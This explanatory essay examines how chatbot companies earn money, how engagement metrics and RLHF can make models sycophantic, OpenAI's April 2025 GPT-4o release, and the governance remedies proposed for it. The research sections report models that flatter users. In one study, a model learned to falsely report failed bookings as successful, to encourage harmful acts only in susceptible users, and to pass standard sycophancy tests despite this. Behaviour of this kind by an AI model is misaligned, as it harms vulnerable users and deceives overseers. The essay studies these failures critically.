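# Chatbot engagement incentives and company transparency about user harms

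## How chatbot companies earn money and measure use

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in late 2022. It had more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). People use chatbots for homework, letters, computer code, medical questions and shopping, and some also use them for companionship. Companionship is the only purpose of companion apps, which firms market mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to.

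Chatbot companies have commercial reasons to want people to return often. They also keep the conversations, which contain most of the evidence about how frequent use affects people. Judging whether a company gains from use that harms its customers requires knowing how it earns money and what it measures. Both differ somewhat from social media, mainly because each chatbot reply costs the company money to produce.

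### The harms at issue

Dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or decisions in a way that is hard to give up or that replaces other people. A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it agrees with a false belief and helps the user build on it. In the self-harm cases, a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-injury, gave information about methods, or failed to steer the person towards help. Harm to minors includes all of these harms to users under 18, as well as sexual conversation and other material unsuitable for their age.

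Much of what the public knows about such cases at OpenAI comes from *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told one user, an accountant in New York, that he was living in a computer simulation. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, talked with it about suicide for weeks before he took his own life in April 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Because these are only the cases that reporters managed to find, they establish that the harms occur but not how common they are.

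### Where the money comes from

OpenAI lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, sales to companies, usage-based access for developers, and advertising. Each depends on use in a different way.

A consumer subscription is a flat monthly fee. The cheapest ChatGPT subscription in the United States, Go, cost $8 a month in January 2026. The company earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends more messages, but it wants the subscriber to keep paying each month, and people tend to cancel things they have stopped opening. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that if ChatGPT helps people, they will want more of it and "decide to subscribe for the long haul". Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that as the product moves "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this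 predictability strengthens the company's economics.

Developers and many business customers instead pay according to how much they use. They connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Revenue from these customers rises directly with use. Workplace subscriptions combine a plan fee with usage-based charges.

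Companion apps sell subscriptions and extras to people who may already feel attached to the character. Replika, an early companion app, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. This is a clear case of revenue depending on users' attachment, though one app's history is weak evidence about the whole industry.

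Then there is investment, which isn't revenue but pays many of the bills. OpenAI projects capital spending of $115 billion by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and investors who put up money on that scale are buying a share of future growth. User numbers matter to them even when the users pay nothing yet. Friar describes a cycle in which adoption brings revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power produces better models that attract more users. By her figures OpenAI's annualised revenue went from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. (An annualised rate, or run rate, takes the sales of a recent period and scales them up to twelve months.)

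OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by October 2026, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). The $70 billion figure that circulated in September came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using the method of its rival Anthropic, which counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This shortfall gives the company a strong incentive to look for growth from any source.

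### Counting users and keeping chat logs

Active users are people who use a product at least once in a given period, usually a day or a week. Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time. For example, if 100 people try a chatbot on a Monday and 40 use it again a week later, one-week retention is 40%. Session length is how long a single visit lasts, in minutes or messages.

None of these numbers separates good use from bad. Someone who asks for one recipe and someone who talks to a chatbot all night, every night, each count as one weekly user. A long session can be an engineer fixing a program or a person experiencing a delusion. Retention is also ambiguous, since people return both to things that help them and to things they can't stop using.

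OpenAI adopted these measures fairly late. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues, who were used to judging a system by how impressive it was, objected and asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and it influenced the decision to release an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

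A chat log contains both sides of a conversation, its dates, the account details and the model version. The dates and account details are enough to calculate every measure of engagement above. To find out whether a user was in danger, somebody has to read the text or run a classifier (an automated tool that labels conversations) on it. OpenAI was measuring engagement in the spring of 2025, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators, who searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, had not yet begun to look for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company has since started to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

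### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). But on 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test adverts at the bottom of answers for American users of the free version and the Go plan (Fortune, 2026). The test began in February. According to OpenAI's announcement, subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans see no adverts, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This offer suggests that OpenAI treats advertising as a way to fund free messages.

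OpenAI's system chooses an advert by matching what advertisers have submitted to the topic of the conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, to past chats and other context. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a purpose-built language model that infers what the user wants over several turns, followed by an auction among advertisers. According to OpenAI, advertisers in most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase, rather than for time spent in the app. A short conversation about which running shoes to buy can therefore earn more than a long one unrelated to any advertiser's products.

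When OpenAI launched its advertising business, it promised that adverts would be clearly labelled and would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not sell them data. The promise most relevant to engagement, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), was "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also promised to keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as mental health. Its ad policies define "personal vulnerability" to include grief, loneliness and relationship distress, and at launch they restricted or barred advertising in areas such as dating.

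Critics doubt that this will last. Reece thinks a company that makes money from adverts will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to Facebook, which, according to the Wall Street Journal, kept carrying damaging adverts after it knew of the harm. The center adds that outsiders without access to the training process can't check whether answers have shifted in an advertiser's favour. It also expects advertisers to want more than a labelled box, and OpenAI's own plans give that some support, since the company said in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. Both critics are arguing about where the incentives lead, and neither offers a case in which an advert changed an answer.

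The ad business is growing very fast from a small base. Six weeks into the test, its annualized revenue was $100 million, according to Newswav's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*. By 31 August 2026 it was $1 billion. In early December, Friar put it at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Christmas shopping may explain some of that last increase.

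Advertising revenue is small relative to the number of users. In August, it was running at $1 billion a year across 1 billion weekly users, or about $1 per user per year. That was 2% of total revenue of roughly $50 billion. The December rate works out at up to $3 per user and about 6% of revenue. Revenue per person who sees adverts must be higher, because these averages include paying subscribers and people in countries without adverts. In August, one Go subscriber paying $96 a year brought in about as much as the adverts shown to 96 average users. Advertising can't yet be the main reason OpenAI wants people to return, but it may become so. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks the parallel with those companies is loose but that OpenAI plainly hopes to repeat their growth.

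### When another message pays

Members supply most of the material on a social network, and another minute of scrolling costs the company very little while making room for another advert. A chatbot, by contrast, has to compute each new reply, and replies late in a long conversation tend to cost more because the model has to process the text that came before.

Companies do not publish the cost of a message, but public figures give a rough range. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites an estimate of just over $9 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2025. Users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, they would send about 900 billion a year, and each would cost about 1 cent if the whole computing bill went to answering them. The bill also covered training new models and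 serving developers, so 1 cent is probably too high. A low estimate comes from Friar's remark that OpenAI can deliver its models at "cents per million tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). At 50 cents per million, a message and reply that together took 1,000 tokens of processing would cost 0.05 cents.

UNU also gives just over 700 million weekly users for the same period, which works out to about 3.6 messages a day per user, or 1,300 a year. The table combines that average with advertising income from August and December 2026. It mixes figures from two different years, and its middle row is a value between the two estimates.

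| Assumed cost of one message | Yearly cost of 1,300 messages | Left from $1 of adverts | Left from $3 of adverts | Messages a month that use up an $8 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cents | $0.65 | $0.35 | $2.35 | 16,000 |
| 0.2 cents | $2.60 | −$1.60 | $0.40 | 4,000 |
| 1 cent | $13.00 | −$12.00 | −$10.00 | 800 |

Whether an average free user brings in enough money to cover their cost therefore depends heavily on a number that outsiders don't have. The answer is a little clearer for very heavy users. Someone on the Go plan who sends 200 messages a day sends about 6,000 a month. At 0.2 cents per message, they cost $12 a month and bring in $8. If the same person had a free account and talked mostly about loneliness, there would be few or no adverts to offset the cost.

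Extra use can still earn a company money indirectly, for example by making subscribers more likely to renew. Suppose a product change leads a Go subscriber to send 200 more messages a month. At 0.2 cents a message, those cost the company 40 cents. The change covers that cost if it raises the chance that the person renews for another month at $8 by more than 5 percentage points, leaving aside the cost of serving them in that month. At 1 cent a message, the chance would have to rise by more than 25 points, which seems unlikely to result from 200 messages. On these assumptions, a company's ideal customer uses the chatbot briefly every day and keeps paying. A conversation that lasts for hours is valuable to the company mainly as a sign that the person will return.

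Heavy use also earns a company money when a flat price does not cover all of it. ChatGPT subscriptions have usage limits. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026 and told subscribers that they would reach their limits 40% faster on its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and those who want to continue may have to buy credits or a bigger plan. Beyond the limit, each message brings in revenue again, much as developers' use does. A free user who costs the company a few dollars a year still adds to the count of active users that investors see.

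The familiar charge against social media companies, that they earn more the longer people use them, therefore needs changes before it applies to chatbots. The long late-night conversations in the harm cases may well be among OpenAI's least profitable per message. This supports the company's denial that it maximises time spent, but it is a much weaker defence against the charge that it wants people to form a habit.

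### Meta, the companion apps and Anthropic

Incentives differ between companies. Meta offers its assistant for free inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. A conversation with the assistant can earn Meta money even if it contains no adverts, by keeping someone in an app that shows them. In October 2025 Meta also announced that it would use what people discuss with its AI to choose the adverts and posts they see. Its incentives are therefore the closest to those of social media, although it also has to pay for the computing behind each reply. Google, the other large advertising company with a chatbot, was still saying in January 2026 that it had no plans for adverts in its Gemini app.

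Companion apps have the most direct interest in user attachment because their customers pay for it. They have the same costs as other chatbot companies, and an app that rents its model from another company pays for every message, which makes a flat subscription with unlimited talk risky to sell. Charging separately for extras, as Replika did, avoids this risk and charges users for the moments they care about most.

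Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, earns most of its money from businesses and developers, a good part of it through cloud companies. It publicly opposes advertising in chatbots. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials ridiculing OpenAI after OpenAI's advertising plans became known, and Snyder's *Advertising in AI Chatbots* describes OpenAI's biggest competitors as presenting themselves as ad-free. Without ads, Anthropic has one less reason to seek engagement, but it still needs consumer subscribers to renew, and it earns more when its metered business customers use more. Because its typical heavy user is a programmer at work, Anthropic probably gains less from a lonely person's daily visit than a company that depends on consumers does, though the difference is one of degree.

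### "Healthy engagement" and the Code Orange

OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". In August 2025 it wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," OpenAI added, and on the same day it introduced break reminders for long sessions. It also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

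These statements are consistent with one another and with the arithmetic above. A company can sincerely decline to maximise minutes and still work hard to increase the number of days people use its product. But returning is also a form of engagement, and it doesn't always show that the product is useful. Most people, most of the time, come back because they find it useful, but some come back because they have grown dependent, and OpenAI can't identify those users from a retention figure alone.

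Four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees in October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. GPT-5, the default model since August, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some people had complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

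Daily users could rise by 5% without any new customers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI does not publish how many days a week the average user comes on, but if it was four, about 457 million people would have used ChatGPT on a typical day, and an increase in the average to 4.2 days would have raised that number by 5%. The company could have reached the goal by making ChatGPT more useful, by making it warmer again, or by winning people over from Google. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish which of these the staff pursued. In January 2026 Friar wrote that daily and weekly users were both still reaching record highs, but gave no number for either.

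## How user reactions shape training and release decisions

A goal such as 5% more daily users can affect a chatbot's behavior through both training and release decisions. Companies use people's reactions in training, which changes what the model tends to write, and again when they choose which finished version to release. Either use can make the chatbot more flattering, even if no one at the company asked for that.

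### From a thumbs-up to a new version

A user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or picks the better of two answers side by side. Each click concerns a single answer. To learn from it more widely, a company trains a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge answers nobody has rated. In the usual method people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model gives each answer a score r so that

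P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's recorded choices as closely as possible. If people chose flattering answers slightly more often than candid ones, whatever their reasons, flattering answers end up with slightly higher scores.

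The chatbot then trains against the scores. OpenAI set out its own steps in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first show the model examples of ideal answers. They then give it prompts, score what it writes, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This second step is reinforcement learning, and when the scores come from human judgments people in the field call it RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and each signal has a weight. With only two signals the total would be

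R = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on users' approval. OpenAI's post gives no weights, so the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
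| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Flattery scores highest once w, the weight on the approval signal, passes about 0.43. Only this weight changes from row to row. The signal itself stays the same, and it may be useful most of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small lead in the score can produce a large change in behaviour. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users when the facts or their interests do not warrant it.) In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βR), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. R is the answer's score, and β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. Suppose the model flatters in 20% of its answers before training. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer scores 0.12 higher than the alternative,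 and training raises its share to 45% if β is 10 and to 73% if β is 20. At a weight of 0.2, training with β at 20 cuts flattery to about 1%. The size of the shift also depends on the starting point, because a model that almost never flatters has very little flattery to amplify.

OpenAI chooses between several candidate versions of a model by running A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. Analysts compare the groups' thumbs-up rates, choices between answers and "usage patterns". Users' approval therefore influences both the model's training and OpenAI's choice of version. A version that has learned to flatter will tend to do well in these tests.

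### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April 2025 update, engineers built many versions with slightly different training recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests and tried those out on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

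HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. One member told the newspaper that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday.

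Users complained about the ChatGPT update at once. One mocked it by proposing a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious effects, saying the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night staff rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the update's effects. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

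OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes it as more balanced and puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. But Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI kept it because reverting further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the most extreme version but left a milder form of the same problem.

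OpenAI's investigation traced the fault to the training weights. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. Together, OpenAI wrote, they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. That is the move from the top row of the table towards the bottom one, though OpenAI called its assessment early and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

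The two accounts disagree about the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some worried more about tone and style and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The newspaper's sources describe a channel devoted to sycophancy. Part of the difference may be a matter of wording, since over-the-top validation can be described as either a problem of tone or sycophancy. OpenAI's post also leaves out the finding about users returning daily and says that the users who tried the model liked it. Both accounts agree that staff had a subjective warning and good numbers, and that the company went with the numbers, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call".

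OpenAI had no sycophancy data to weigh against user reactions because it did not test for sycophancy before releases, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour prohibited flattery. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI definitely should have had one, but he also asked what it would have shown.

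OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to try some updates on volunteers first, and to let personality problems block a release even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That could mean asking people months later whether ChatGPT's advice turned out well, which would come close to measuring benefit, or checking whether they still use it, which would measure retention.

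### What people reward in advice

The users who liked HH in the A/B test were probably not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models take the user's side. On average, the models affirmed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had ruled against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. When given statements about deception, forged signatures and other harmful conduct, the models approved of the conduct in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

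Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and were randomly assigned an approving or a disapproving version. In these live chats, the approving version increased people's belief that they had been in the right by 25% and reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things by 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Neither telling people that the reply came from an AI nor making its tone more neutral significantly changed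 the effect on their judgment.

People preferred the version that had this effect on them. They rated its answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. A company that trained on those ratings, or used them to choose a version, would end up with the sycophantic one.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 13%. It is based on intentions that participants stated minutes after the conversation, and in the live chats it amounts to about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. The comparison was also harsh. According to the preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified,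 and morally unacceptable". Some of the preference may be dislike of a chatbot that condemned users for eight rounds, more than liking for the first. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The study is good evidence that people reward approval over censure, but a company more often has to choose between flattery and tactful candour. How many users it would lose by choosing candour is still unknown.

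### What an average hides

Satisfaction scores and return rates are averages over everyone in a test group, so they can hide a serious but rare harm. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In a hypothetical A/B test with a million users in each group, 700 people (0.07%) show such signs with the old version and 1,000 (0.10%) with the new one.

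Those 300 extra cases have almost no effect on a satisfaction score. If the average is 80 out of 100 and all 300 people give a zero, it falls by 0.024 of a point. If they are enthralled and give 100, it rises slightly. But a new version that brings back an extra 1% of its million users the next day gains 10,000 visits, which is easy to see on a chart. The same version would add about 240,000 cases if released to 800 million weekly users.

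A company of OpenAI's size has enough data to test for such a rise. In groups of 10,000, the expected counts would be 7 and 10, and chance alone often produces a gap like that. With around 150,000 people in each group, a test would detect the rise about four times out of five. Random assignment would give both groups about the same share of people who were going to become ill anyway, so the company could attribute the excess to the new version. To count the cases, however, it would have to run a classifier over the conversations, which OpenAI was not yet doing when it tested HH. A short test would also miss harm that takes weeks to develop.

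### Training that finds the susceptible users

An average hides even more when a chatbot behaves badly only towards the people who will reward it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback can produce such a chatbot. The researchers studied this feedback partly because it is commercially appealing, since it costs companies nothing to collect and a chatbot that pleases users gets more use.

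The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that was already safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In each round the chatbot held thousands of short conversations, and training then made the approved answers more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one of the four settings, the chatbot had to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

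At first every simulated user rewarded the bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward bad answers, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use details about each user to tell the groups apart, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2%. This happened whether or not those details described the user as gullible. The model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered its harmful answers.

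Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. They mixed ordinary safety data into each training round, up to 75% of the total, but the chatbot kept encouraging the susceptible users even as its scores on the standard tests improved. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the screening stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip.

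The study used only simulated users, and the researchers designed some of them to be susceptible. It therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many there are. The models were small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and were trained almost entirely on approval, whereas ChatGPT's reward mixes several signals. The contrast with HH is still worrying. HH flattered everybody, including people who noticed and complained, and OpenAI caught it within two days. A version that flattered only one user in fifty would draw far fewer complaints and pass the same A/B test.

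### Chai's reward for staying in the conversation

Chai Research used the behaviour of real users to shape its chatbot's replies. Its companion app lets people talk with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Paying people to label replies is slow and expensive, so its researchers looked for signals in users' conversations instead. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, counted a reply as good if the user went on talking after it. They trained a reward model on such labels from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot itself was not trained on these scores.

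In A/B tests this made conversations up to 70% longer. The researchers also compared three versions of the reward over 30 days, each against a chatbot without one. The second version counted a reply as good if the user did not press the button for requesting a different one.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
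| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that produced the longest conversations improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the ranking of the lower two rows is uncertain, but the gap between them and the first row is probably real. This result fits the economics of a chatbot business, where return visits are worth more than long ones. Choosing among 16 replies made conversations longer still, but each doubling of the number of replies doubles the computing bill, so Chai's researchers stayed with four.

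This early work used a weak model and did not measure how users fared, and some results in the paper are still placeholders. It matters historically because a company chose its chatbot's replies by how likely they were to keep users engaged, said so, and published the gains. Interest in time spent continued at least for a while, since *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares chatbots in A/B tests by the average time each visiting user spends. OpenAI's account of its own training, by contrast, describes approval ratings in the reward and usage patterns in the A/B tests, but does not mention rewarding the model for session length or return visits.

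### A model of engagement without benefit

Approval and return visits both stand in for something that companies cannot observe directly, which is whether the product did the person any good. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a formal model of how engagement and benefit come apart. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind. Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the deliberate side's interests count as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

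- v is the average value of one item to the deliberate side.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the way people eat potato chips.

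For the first part of a visit the user still wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. After that the user has had enough, but impulse can keep the visit going for another p/(1−p) items on average, and each of those costs W. Adding the parts gives

Expected length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Expected benefit = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

A user who expects a negative benefit stays away altogether. The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

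| Content | q | p | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| More lasting interest, not moreish | 0.87 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Visits are equally long in the last two rows, but users benefit a good deal from one kind and not at all from the other. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell which kind it is providing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Beyond that point people quit abruptly, so a company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. In other cases the more moreish content is also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before diverging.

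In a chatbot, the replies correspond to the posts, and flattery or a tempting offer to continue can make them moreish. The fit is loose because a chatbot user has to type something to continue, which gives the user's deliberate side more chances to stop than a video that starts by itself. The model also lends some support to OpenAI's view that people return because they find ChatGPT useful, since nobody in the model makes a visit they expect to regret. But that support holds only if people correctly predict how much they will benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. A false claim like this can lead a user to expect more benefit from the next conversation than he will get.

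### Commercial motive or side effect

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, yet it still harms them because it treats what they do as a guide to what they want. Sycophancy can also develop without bad intent. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in existing human preference data that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Raters paid by the hour at a laboratory with no customers could therefore teach a model to flatter.

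According to Shapira and colleagues, even light training makes a model more sycophantic if, on prompts where the user holds a false belief, answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. In their computational experiments such gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. Their argument does not involve revenue. A survey of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues also suggests that sycophancy is not tied to one business model. It found sycophancy in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and in open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose makers earn their money in quite different ways. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages use. This is a reasonable inference from what their participants preferred, but they did not study any developer's decisions.

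A chatbot's flattery is therefore not enough to show a profit motive. Comparing companies would give better evidence. If revenue matters, models from firms that depend on consumers returning should flatter more than models from firms that sell mainly to businesses, after accounting for differences in size, date and training method. Eleven models are too few to separate these effects.

Internal decisions are more informative, and HH is the best public example. The mistaken weighting looks like a technical error, because a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong, and each change had passed its own test. The release is harder to describe as a technical accident, since staff had warned about the model and, according to the employees, its effect on whether users returned daily was among the results in its favour. Even this does not prove the motive, because a manager who sincerely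 believes that people return to what helps them will make the same decision as one who wants growth above all else.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, treats reliance on satisfaction scores, which track users' interests only roughly, as at first a failure of competence. It can become disloyalty if the company knows that the scores mislead and leaves the fault alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. OpenAI's record on correcting such faults is mixed. It withdrew HH within days, but loud complaints made that decision easy. It kept GG while knowing that GG flattered users, though as far as anyone has reported, it did so more for coding and mathematics than for engagement. The strongest point in its favour is that in August it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, even though some users were bound to miss the warmth, but the Code Orange followed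 only two months later.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The change penalizes agreement while keeping the chatbot as close as possible to the one that ordinary training would have produced. If it works in practice and is easy to adopt, a company that declines to use it will need a reason, which would make its motives easier to judge. But the method requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is feasible for arithmetic and much harder for a family quarrel.

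The evidence so far indicates that ordinary preference training is enough to make a chatbot sycophantic, and that OpenAI released a sycophantic version at least once partly because of a measure of return visits. The evidence does not support the claim that the company set out to flatter people.

### Separating growth teams from behaviour teams

Lange's remedy starts from the law on trustees. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because beneficiaries are entitled to a judgment free of that conflict of interest. Lange argues that a company whose chatbot invites people to rely on it over months is in a similar position, because it wants them engaged and also controls the training that shapes what the chatbot tells them. Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement and retention from the teams that decide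 on training, evaluation and when to intervene in a conversation. Independent reviewers would check training against users' interests, the company would record its reasons for each decision, and identifiable people would be accountable.

The HH episode suggests that separate teams would not be enough. Model Behavior was already a distinct group with its own view of the model, and the company overruled it. The behaviour team would also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's promise to let personality problems block a launch partly addresses this, but the final decision stays with a company that also has growth targets.

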